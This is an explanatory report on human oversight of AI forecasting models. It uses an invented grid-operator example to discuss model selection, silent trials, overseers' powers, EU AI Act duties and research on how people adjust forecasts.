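Urgency can have the same effect. Under the 2026 bank guidance, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. This is reasonable in an emergency, but an organisation can also claim urgency whenever a project is late. An exception should have an expiry date, after which the organisation stops using the model unless it has passed validation.

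### Recording the reasons

The operator should record who made the decision, what the reviewer objected to and how the developers answered. It should also record the best argument for the model it didn't choose, and what result would have changed its mind. For example:

> We chose model B because we expect overseers to catch 60% of its faults but only 20% of model A's. Model A is more accurate without oversight. We would have chosen model A if the gap between the shares of faults caught had been 20 percentage points or less.

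A useful reason for selecting a model is one that somebody could check a year later and find wrong. "Selected after a comprehensive evaluation" fails this test, as does a list of the chosen model's strengths that would read equally well with a rejected model's name at the top.

The record should also include dissent, so that if the reviewer thought the 60% hit rate was too optimistic, the people running the system know to watch it.

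### A trial that affects nothing

Before launch, the operator can run both models every day and log their forecasts while the schedulers keep using the present system. Hospitals do this too, and Poursoltan and colleagues call it silent deployment. This trial uses live data, so it can reveal problems that don't appear in tidy historical files, such as a feed that regularly arrives too late. It also shows how many alerts each model would produce.

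In a 60-day trial, each of the grid operator's models would make 6,000 forecasts, of which about 300 would be faulty. The operator could use these 6,000 forecasts to estimate the error without faults, the fault rate and the extra error in a faulty forecast. The 300 faulty forecasts would be weaker evidence than 300 independent faults, because one broken feed can cause many faults at once.

A silent trial can't estimate the hit rate, the false-alarm rate or the harm from needless overrides, because nobody is overriding the forecasts. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where a silent trial can establish whether a model is accurate locally but not whether outcomes improve once people act on it. The grid operator would choose the wrong model if it relied on the trial alone. The trial would confirm that model A is 2 MW more accurate, but the operator would need a separate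 test of its overseers to discover that model B does better with them.

Forecasts of electricity demand are easier to score than predictions of illness. If a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. A demand forecast usually has little effect on demand, so the operator can keep scoring its model the same way after launch. The exception is when the operator responds to a forecast shortage by paying factories to use less electricity.

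A trial is worth running only if its results can change the decision. Poursoltan and colleagues list several possible responses: recalibrating the model, changing its alert threshold, testing it further and deferring its introduction. The operator is unlikely to do any of these if it has already announced the launch date or runs the trial only in mild spring weather. It should also keep the trial forecasts from the schedulers, who might otherwise start acting on them.

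### When to reopen the decision

Model B won under particular conditions, and the operator should look at the choice again if they change. The tie points are a start: a gap in hit rates of 20 points, corrections that remove half the extra error, or a fault rate of 2.5%. But watching each figure separately isn't enough. Suppose that the gap falls from 40 to 30 points, corrections remove 70% of the extra error and the fault rate drops to 4%. None of these reaches its tie point, yet the overseers' extra hits with model B are now worth only:

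$$0.04 \times 200 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 1.68 \text{ MW}$$

This is less than model B's 2 MW disadvantage, so model A is ahead again. The operator should regularly recalculate the whole formula with current figures.

Some changes should reopen the decision without waiting for the figures. Under READY's rules for repeating a test, researchers recalculate from existing records if only an assumption or the target has changed. If the definition of success changes, they can rescore the old runs, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs. A material change to the system, its environment or the type of cases requires new runs. The grid operator would therefore recalculate if it raised its estimate of the harm from needless overrides, and run a new test if it received a new version of model B.

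The 2026 bank guidance also covers changes in a model's purpose. A model chosen for next-day schedules might gradually come to be used to plan next month's maintenance, though nobody tested it for that.

The operator also needs to keep logging model A's forecasts after launch. Otherwise it will know when model B gets worse but not whether model A would have done any better, since the same heatwave might have made both less accurate. Logging takes little work compared with a second trial, but somebody must compare the logs and be able to reopen the decision without permission from whoever made it. An annual review will probably just confirm the decision if it has no thresholds and is chaired by the manager who chose model B.

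## Who oversees the running system and what powers they need

Once a forecasting model is in daily use, an organisation has to decide who may change a single forecast, who may replace the model and who may stop using it. If nobody has written this down, staff may discover the gaps only during a failure.

### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, experts in computing, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, discussing how people can oversee AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises the discussions, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops them into a framework, with a template for organisations to fill in.

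One definition of human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. At least one person monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law require it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

Oversight needs to be deliberate. A scheduler at the hypothetical grid operator might happen to notice an odd forecast, which is useful, but the operator can't rely on this unless it has given someone the job of checking for odd forecasts, with the training and time to do it.

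Gaube and colleagues describe three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they override the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, ideally making people and system together better than either alone. Model B has an error of 42 MW by itself and 36.95 MW with its overseers. To claim full synergy, the operator would also have to show that forecasters working without a model have an error above 36.95 MW.

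The framework separates the work itself (the task layer) from the activity of watching over it (the oversight layer). These layers describe roles, so one person can have a role in both. The operator, having chosen model B, could fill in the task layer like this:

- **Task:** forecast next-day demand in 100 regions, so that enough generation is ready. The risks are shortages and wasted fuel.
- **AI system:** model B, which produces point forecasts automatically. Its known weaknesses are broken weather feeds and unusual days.
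- **People:** the schedulers, who decide how much generation to commit.
- **Organisation:** the schedulers receive the forecasts at 4 pm and commit generation at 5 pm.

### Who can do what

Oversight happens on at least three levels in the framework. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at results over a longer period and changes the model, or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. (Gaube and colleagues define this last level as monitoring in real time, but their own example is slower: a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining.)

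On each level, people go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Here is the template for the grid operator:

| (invented example) | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | overseer on shift | model manager | compliance officer |
| Monitors | today's forecasts and input data | errors and overrides over several weeks | logs, contracts and legal duties |
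| Assesses | whether a forecast could cause a shortage tomorrow | whether the model is getting worse | whether the operator is meeting its obligations |
| Decides by | written limits and own judgment | the joint error of model and overseers | the law and the supplier's instructions |
| Can intervene by | changing one forecast | retraining the model, or replacing it after a new selection procedure | asking the head of the control room to stop using the model |

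Suppose one region's temperature feed freezes at 12°C on a hot July day. The overseer can catch this only if the screen displays the temperature, and must then notice the reading and recognise it as a fault rather than a cold spell. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, so hit and false-alarm rates are suitable measures of it. The overseer then assesses the risk. On a hot day, a forecast based on 12°C is probably too low because it leaves out demand from air conditioning. The overseer decides to replace the forecast with last week's demand, makes the change, checks that the schedulers have received it and tells the model manager. If this is the third frozen feed that month, the model manager can add an automatic alarm so that catching the next one doesn't depend on somebody noticing it.

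The table has a serious gap because only the head of the control room can stop using the model. Suppose the weather feed fails for the whole country at 4 pm on a Sunday, when the head is at home. At three minutes per forecast, the overseer can correct 20 of the 100 regions before 5 pm. The overseer therefore needs an emergency power to switch every region to last week's demand for one day, after which the head decides what to do. Last week's demand is a poor guide if that week included a public holiday, but it is probably better than 80 forecasts based on missing weather data.

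In air traffic control, one of the cases Gaube and colleagues worked through, controllers and their supervisors already have such a power. They can immediately override a recommendation, and they can disable a system that malfunctions. The completed template also calls for logs of intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path, so that experts can trace why a prediction was wrong. For the grid operator, the equivalent would be to store each forecast with the temperature that model B used to make it.

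Filling in the template for a hiring system revealed a different problem, which was that each of the two official overseers might rely on the other to act. These examples suggest that the exercise is worth spending an afternoon on. But the people who filled in the templates had also helped write the framework, and they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors as a result. A completed template records who is supposed to act, but it isn't evidence that they do.

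### Before or after the decision

An overseer's power also depends on when they can intervene. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, content moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree overseer. In 2022 the Board restored a Facebook post that a partly automated system had removed.

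In forecasting, only first-degree oversight can reduce the error in today's decision. Correcting Tuesday's demand forecast on Wednesday may help prevent the next fault, but it does nothing for anyone who lost power on Tuesday, whereas restoring a removed post late still does some good.

At the grid operator, what the same overseer can do depends on the time. Correcting a forecast at 4:50 pm changes how much generation the schedulers commit, but at 5:10 pm the overseer can only ask them to revise the plan, perhaps by starting an expensive power station at short notice.

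Late corrections could even change which model is better. The operator expects overseers to catch 60% of model B's faults. If a third of those catches came after 5 pm, only 40% of the faults would be corrected in time, and the joint error would be:

$$32 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 200 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 38.95 \text{ MW}$$

That is exactly model A's joint error if all corrections to model A arrive in time. The operator should therefore record when each override reaches the schedulers and count late ones separately.

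Laux points out that developers influence decisions too. If a bank's software rejects card payments above a certain fraud score, whoever chose that score influences every rejection, even if nobody looks at individual payments. If the grid operator's software sends only unusual forecasts to the overseer, the person who sets the threshold determines which faults the overseer has a chance to catch. The template should also include that person.

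Second-degree overseers can have poor incentives, for instance when outside auditors want their client to hire them again. Laux suggests rotating auditors, but recognises that each new one has to learn the system from scratch.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Having the right powers on paper isn't enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. A forecaster at the grid operator could lack any of them:

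| Condition | What it means | How a forecaster could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | the schedulers' software copies the model's figures at 4 pm and ignores later overrides |
| Epistemic access | knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | the screen shows a forecast of 1,000 MW but not that the weather feed stopped at noon |
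| Self-control | being able to choose an action and carry it out | after four hours of approving forecasts, the forecaster can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | managers criticise overrides that turn out badly but never mention missed faults |

A forecaster without causal power has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The forecaster can enter a new number on the override screen, but the schedule does not change. This is worse than having no override screen, because everyone believes that someone is in control.

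Some measures help with one condition but harm another. Requiring overseers to explain every override could encourage them to pay attention and gather better information. However, an overseer who can't easily put a suspicion into words may leave a faulty forecast alone to avoid writing the explanation. The operator could reduce this problem by occasionally asking overseers to explain approvals as well.

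*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or on areas where they had learned the AI was weak. The study recorded their experiences, so it doesn't show which approach caught the most errors.

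The grid operator's overseers have far more time, three minutes per forecast, but they spend five hours a day reviewing 100 forecasts, of which 95 are sound. Showing them fewer forecasts would help them stay alert, but they would have no chance to catch faults that the selection software missed. The operator should therefore add a few forecasts chosen at random.

### Responsibility without power

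According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They summarise their account as:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \text{Moral Responsibility} + \text{Fitting Intentions}$$

If this is right, an organisation can't make overseers responsible just by naming them in a document. A forecaster whose overrides never reach the schedulers isn't to blame for a shortage, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

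Overseers seem to notice when they have no real say. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not how well they oversee, but a forecaster who feels that overrides make no difference has little reason to keep looking for faults.

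The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because this varies with the task. They are therefore more useful for diagnosing a problem than for proving that oversight works. An overseer might seem well informed, alert and conscientious but still add more error through needless overrides than they remove through corrections. That person presumably lacks epistemic access in some way, but the operator would find out only by measuring the results. If the hit rate is low, the operator can then check each condition to look for the cause.

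### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this legally required, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 covers the system's design and Article 26 covers its use.

Under Article 14, the provider (normally the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Langer and colleagues explain, the measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or tells the user's organisation what to do. Overseers must be able to:

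- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

Laux found these abilities in the European Commission's original proposal, and the final Act kept them. During negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to exclude human interference that would increase the risk or worsen performance, but the final list has no such exception. A rule requiring overseers to get a second opinion before very large overrides is probably still compatible with the final list, because a person has the last word. Software that refused those overrides would be harder to justify.

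Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer's other main duties include following the instructions for use, monitoring the system and keeping logs (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

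If the grid operator buys model B, the supplier is the provider and the operator is the deployer. If the operator develops the model for its own use, it has the duties of both.

The two articles cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well but contain much less on self-control and intentions. An overseer with good training and a working stop button might satisfy an inspector even if they are exhausted or their bonus depends on approving forecasts quickly.

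### Which forecasts are high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, is organised by area and not by technique, so a forecasting model's status depends on what people use it for. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas. In electricity supply, the list covers AI systems intended as safety components. Some common forecasting uses would probably fall as follows:

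| Use of the forecast | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's sales next month | not high-risk | not on the list |
| Whether a particular person will repay a loan | high-risk | credit assessment |
| Electricity demand, to schedule generation cheaply | probably not high-risk | concerns efficiency |
| Electricity demand, to decide how much reserve prevents a power cut | unclear | a failure might endanger people |

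The last two rows could describe the same model. Which one applies depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Union tried to clarify in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Two of the three paragraphs it added to Article 6 bear on the grid operator's case. Under paragraph 1a, a system isn't a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of things like service efficiency or performance optimisation. Under paragraph 1b, it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

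The grid operator could argue from paragraph 1a that model B only makes scheduling more efficient. The Omnibus's introductory text supports this, because it ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose. However, a forecast that is 230 MW too low might contribute to a power cut, which could endanger somebody who depends on a ventilator at home. That would happen only if the schedulers accepted the forecast and the reserve was too small to cover the error. If the test is what could happen when the model fails, the same model might be high-risk on a grid with little reserve but not on one with plenty.

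Guidance from the European Commission may eventually help. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that draft guidance considers realistic failures as well as the stated purpose. However, that passage is about products already covered by EU product rules, such as machinery, and a demand model is not normally one of them.

There is also an exception for AI systems that only perform a "preparatory task", though Langer and colleagues list its interpretation as an open question. Almost every forecast prepares somebody's decision, as a demand forecast does for schedulers, so applying the exception to all such preparation would exempt nearly all forecasting systems. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before launch, and the authorities can ask to see that documentation.

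The operator should also read the supplier's terms. An organisation that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's legal duties. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An operator that bought model B for efficient scheduling and later used it to set safety reserves could therefore take on the provider's duties without having a right to the original supplier's documents.

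### Dates and missing standards

High-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. The first date would apply to the grid operator if its model is high-risk. Older guidance, including the paper by Dennstädt and colleagues, still gives the August 2026 deadline.

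Providers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not, previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and they now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The new duty is easier to satisfy with an online course, even if staff retain little from it.

The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on several subjects, including measures and procedures for human oversight. Laux surveyed the international standards that existed that August and found none that explained how to make oversight effective.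 Companies still lacked the European standards they needed when the EU adopted the Omnibus three years later.

Even with a finished standard, inspectors may be unable to tell whether oversight works. Gaube and colleagues note that compliance criteria are hard to turn into tests, and that the usual evaluation methods may not suit a mixture of people, software and organisation. An inspector can confirm that model A has an override button and that its overseers attended a course, but neither article sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. An operator whose overseers catch 20% of faults could therefore have the same paperwork as one whose overseers catch 60%.

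Laux concluded that the Commission's proposal didn't require anyone to test empirically whether oversight was effective. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, suggests a stricter rule, under which public bodies would have to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they use such a system. Laux is sympathetic, but notes that this needs a workable benchmark, which may not exist for questions such as whether a decision was fair. Demand forecasting has one, because the grid operator learns the actual demand the next day and can compare it with both the model's forecast and the overseer's correction.

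## What happens when people adjust forecasts

How much an overseer's corrections achieve depends first on which forecasts the overseer sees.

### How a forecast reaches a person

The simplest arrangement is for people to review every forecast, which takes the overseers at the hypothetical grid operator five hours a day. The alternatives save time because the overseers don't read most of the forecasts.

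An exception rule sends a forecast to a person if the forecast meets a preset condition. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes how Prophet, a forecasting model for organisations with many series, flags a forecast if the model does worse than a simple benchmark or its percentage error passes a threshold. Rules like these find regions where the model is getting worse, but they won't reveal that a weather feed broke an hour ago. Because a rule catches only the kinds of fault someone has anticipated, the grid operator would need another rule about today's data, such as flagging any region whose temperature reading hasn't changed for three hours.

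An uncertainty limit sends the forecasts with the widest ranges to a person. This requires a model that produces ranges, and it misses wrong forecasts that have narrow ranges. If a temperature feed gets stuck at 12°C on a hot day, the range may still be narrow, because 12°C is an ordinary temperature.

Most forecasts are sound, so a random sample contains few faults, but it can reveal a kind of fault that nobody anticipated. In many fields, a random sample is also the only way to estimate how many errors were in forecasts that nobody read, though the grid operator can get that number from the next day's meter readings.

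Some forecasts may not be worth a person's time. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* describes how Olavson's data-science team at Google weighs the cost that human intervention saves in one forecasting cycle against the time it takes. Forecasts of data-centre capacity deserve a lot of review because Google plans the buildings years ahead and a shortage is expensive. Olavson thinks that forecasts updated at least daily leave no time for human review and must be automated. That rule would end human review of the grid operator's forecasts, which seems too strict where one bad forecast can contribute to a power cut, but it is a good reason for the overseers not to read all 100.

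### Learning where people are most useful

Rules and limits are guesses about where a person's time will do the most good. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a way to learn where that is during the work. It considers a company that uses AI to estimate many averages, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. The company can also pay for a limited number of human answers to correct the estimates, and must decide which questions should get the most.

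If AI predictions are plentiful, the uncertainty left in a question's corrected average is $A/n$. Here $n$ is the number of human answers and $A$ is the variation in those answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If the company knew $A$ for every question, the best allocation would be:

$$n \propto \sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}$$

where $w$ is the importance of the question and $c$ is the cost of one answer. A question with four times as much remaining variation gets only twice as many answers, because each extra answer to the same question helps less than the one before.

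Nobody knows $A$ in advance, so the method estimates it as answers arrive. It first collects three answers per question, then repeatedly picks the question where one more answer is expected to reduce error the most relative to its cost. It gives a bonus to questions with little data so that it doesn't neglect them after an unlucky start.

Ye and colleagues tested this on 68 multiple-choice questions from a real survey, for which a language model had predicted each respondent's answers. They simulated the collection of answers 500 times:

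| Human answers collected | Human answers only, spread evenly | With AI, spread evenly | With AI, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| 2,000 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| 3,000 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| 4,000 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 11.9 |

(The figures are total squared errors over the 68 questions, multiplied by 100.)

Targeting reduced the error by 2.7% at 2,000 answers, compared with spreading the same number evenly. Below about 1,650 answers, spreading them evenly was better, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happened to give the same answer, the question looked easy and targeting shifted to other questions while the estimate was still poor. Spreading answers evenly was also better when the researchers altered the data to make all the questions equally difficult. When they made the differences in difficulty much larger, targeting reduced the error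 by 18%.

Much of this doesn't carry over to reviewing forecasts. In the survey, human answers are the truth that the AI is trying to predict, whereas an overseer can be wrong about tomorrow's demand, and actual demand is known a day later at no extra cost. The square-root rule also relies on averaging many answers to the same question, but a grid operator needs each forecast to be right and would gain little from asking a twentieth person to review it.

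The method better suits an earlier step, such as the demand sensing that Ye and colleagues mention, in which a language model labels customer reviews or chat logs and people check some of the labels. A retailer could target these checks to improve the inputs to its sales forecasts. For routing forecasts, the results mainly suggest that targeting is worthwhile only if regions differ a lot, and that a quiet fortnight is poor evidence that a region needs no attention.

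### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the model's error minus the error after human adjustment, measured on the same cases. A positive value means that people improved the forecasts. Model B's mean absolute error is 42 MW alone and 36.95 MW with its overseers (the joint error used to select it), so its forecast value added is:

$$42 - 36.95 = 5.05 \text{ MW}$$

The overseers gained 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 MW by catching faults and lost 0.95 MW by overriding sound forecasts.

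The comparison has to be between adjusted forecasts and the original forecasts for the same cases, because people tend to adjust the difficult ones. If an overseer greatly improved the 10 worst of 100 forecasts, those 10 might still have larger errors than the 90 unadjusted ones.

Counting successful overrides can be just as misleading. With model B, overseers average 3 hits and 4.75 false alarms a day, so about 61% of their overrides make a forecast worse. But the hits remove 600 MW of error and the false alarms add only 95 MW.

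The same measure can put a value on each way of routing forecasts. Suppose that overseers have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on whatever they review:

| Forecasts reviewed (invented figures) | Hours per day | Faults among them, out of 5 | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 5 | 5 | 5.05 MW |
| The 20 most uncertain | 1 | 4 | 4.64 MW |
| 10 flagged by an exception rule | 0.5 | 3 | 3.53 MW |
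| 20 chosen at random | 1 | 1 | 1.01 MW |

Reviewing only the 20 most uncertain forecasts produces 92% of the benefit of reviewing them all, in a fifth of the time. The benefit stays this high partly because overseers see fewer sound forecasts and so have fewer chances to make one worse. The 92% figure depends heavily on the assumption that those 20 forecasts contain four of the five faults. The operator can check this assumption against past data.

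Some forecasts aren't worth reviewing even when time is free. If a forecast has probability $p$ of being faulty, the expected benefit of having an overseer review it is:

$$0.6 \times 200 \times p - 0.05 \times 20 \times (1-p)$$

This is negative if $p$ is below about 0.8%, so the overseers would do more harm than good in a region where model B almost never fails.

### The direction and size of adjustments

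In supply-chain companies, software usually makes the first forecast and demand planners then adjust it, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues interpret as a general bias towards optimism.

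An upward adjustment can make a forecast worse by being in the wrong direction or by being too large. Suppose a planner raises a sales forecast from 1,000 to 1,100 because of a promotion. If sales are 980, the forecast should have been lowered, and the adjustment increases the error from 20 to 120. If sales are 1,040, the direction is right but the error still grows from 40 to 60. An adjustment in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice the original error.

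The size of an adjustment also matters, according to research at two companies that Feddersen reviews. At a UK healthcare company, large adjustments improved the forecast more often than small ones. At a UK pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments were useful, while upward ones, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average. One reason may be that people make large changes when they know something definite, such as the loss of a customer, and small ones because a line on a graph looks slightly off. Small changes also can't help much, because an adjustment can't reduce the error by more than its own size.

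If software forbids small adjustments, a planner who wants to make one could enter a bigger number instead. Feddersen cites an experiment by Goodwin and others in which overly restrictive software led people to make larger and more harmful adjustments. Asking for a reason seems safer. In another experiment in the same review, making people request an adjustment or give a reason reduced the harmful adjustments and kept the beneficial ones.

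In the company studies, planners chose which forecasts to adjust, so we don't know how well they would have adjusted the others. To find out, someone else would have to choose which forecasts they adjust.

### A field experiment with 1,888 products

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran such an experiment with a multinational consumer-goods supplier. The supplier used software that combined a neural network and a standard statistical model to forecast orders from one of China's largest online retailers.

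The forecasting process had six steps, from checking product codes to releasing the final figures. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three levels of human intervention and kept it there for 50 weeks. For 873 products, nobody intervened. For 746, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps, which were estimating the customer's share of demand and deciding how to weight the supplier's and customer's forecasts. For the other 269, they worked on all six steps, and the extra work is why this group was smaller. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience and didn't know the purpose of the study.

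Revilla and colleagues compared forecasts for 2 and 13 weeks ahead, and separated new products, launched less than six months earlier, from established ones. These are the estimated average errors as a percentage of actual demand:

| | No intervention | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
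| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Full intervention cut the error by about half for established products 13 weeks ahead, but more than doubled it for new products at both horizons. For established products two weeks ahead, intervening in two steps clearly beat both alternatives, although Revilla and colleagues had expected automation to be best for all forecasts at that horizon. For new products, the differences between no intervention and two-step intervention could be due to chance, as could the difference between 50% and 55%.

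A likely explanation is that forecasters know how an established product usually sells and can recognise a real change. New products have little history, so people see patterns in what is mostly noise. In another study in Feddersen's review, experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical method on highly variable series but not on stable ones. Both findings can be true because a planner can know well why a product's sales vary, whereas nobody has much experience of a new product.

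The exact percentages may be unreliable. The experiment lasted 50 weeks, but the analysis uses only the last one, in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting shopping and deliveries. If new products were spread evenly, only about 70 of them received full intervention. Percentage errors also become very large when sales are low.

The grid operator's next-day forecasts are most like forecasts made two weeks ahead for established products. This suggests letting overseers intervene only at a few points where they know something useful. But model B's average error is only about 4% in a region that uses 1,000 MW, which leaves much less room for improvement than a retail forecast that misses by 50%.

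### More accurate forecasts, fewer sales

A bakery company's experience shows why a smaller forecast error isn't always better for the organisation, although forecast value added is based on that assumption. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months, during which the company introduced an AI system for forecasting sales. Staff soon relied on it, and forecast errors fell. When staff overrode the AI, the error increased, so their forecast value added was negative.

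*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as finding that the AI support also reduced waste. But the forecasts fell over time, and sales fell with them. Other things may have affected sales over nearly six years, but low forecasts can cause low sales. If a shop forecasts 80 loaves, bakes 80 and could have sold 100, the till records 80 sales and the forecast looks perfect. A system that learns from those records may never detect the demand for the other 20 loaves.

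Even when the forecast is right on average, baking exactly that amount may be a mistake. Suppose a shop makes €3 on each loaf it sells and loses €1 on each one it throws away, and that demand is equally likely to be 90, 100 or 110 loaves:

| (invented figures) | Average difference from demand | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bake 100 loaves | 6.7 loaves | €286.67 |
| Bake 110 loaves | 10 loaves | €290.00 |

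A manager who raises the forecast from 100 to 110 makes it less accurate but earns the shop more money. A scorecard based only on forecast error would discourage this adjustment.

As with the grid operator's reserve, it is better to leave the forecast at 100 and decide separately to bake 110. If running out costs much more than having too much, Olavson recommends planning for a high level of demand, such as one with only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Keeping the forecast and the decision separate lets the organisation assess how accurate the forecast was and how much the decision cost.

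Unlike the bakery, the grid operator usually sees how much electricity people wanted. But during a power cut, the meters record only the demand that the operator managed to supply. The operator should leave those hours out of the error calculation, or a forecast that caused the shortage by being too low might look accurate.

### Algorithm aversion

People often rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. The same overseer could show both algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias, by trusting the model too much for months and then too little after one embarrassing failure.

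A later study by Dietvorst and Bharti, which Feddersen also reviews, suggests one reason. People become less sensitive to error as errors get larger, so the difference between a perfect forecast and a 40 MW miss feels bigger than the difference between misses of 40 and 80 MW. A forecaster who is exactly right half the time and misses by 100 MW otherwise has an average error of 50 MW. Somebody who puts a high value on being exactly right might still prefer that forecaster to a model that always misses by 40 MW. That preference could be dangerous for a grid operator, because the 100 MW misses are the most likely to cause a shortage.

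High expectations of AI may make people react more strongly to its errors. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners generally lowered forecasts that had been too high and raised those that had been too low, and they reacted more strongly to errors from the AI. Planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved.

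McKinley and colleagues found that performance was the main influence on planners' behaviour, but the summary doesn't include the size of the extra reaction to AI. A strong reaction can be right. If model B has just failed because of a broken feed that nobody has repaired, its overseers should trust it less tomorrow. The reaction becomes a problem when they start changing sound forecasts in other regions.

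### Transparency and partial control

Showing people how a model works might reduce algorithm aversion, because they can see that a forecast has reasons behind it. Letting them control part of the model might also help. Feddersen tested both ideas with 230 people in the United States, recruited online for their experience or interest in management or sales.

Each participant reviewed two-week forecasts for three food products, based on real sales from Walmart. One group saw only the forecast. A second group also saw how Prophet built it up from the general level of sales, yearly and weekly patterns, and special events. The third group saw the same explanation and could redraw the general level and the yearly and weekly patterns. Everyone could change individual forecasts. Participants earned a bonus of up to $1 for each product whose forecast they improved, and lost nothing if they made it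 worse.

| | Forecast only | Explanation | Explanation and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts adjusted | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Amount adjusted, relative to a perfect correction | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| Final error relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Spread of that result (standard deviation) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

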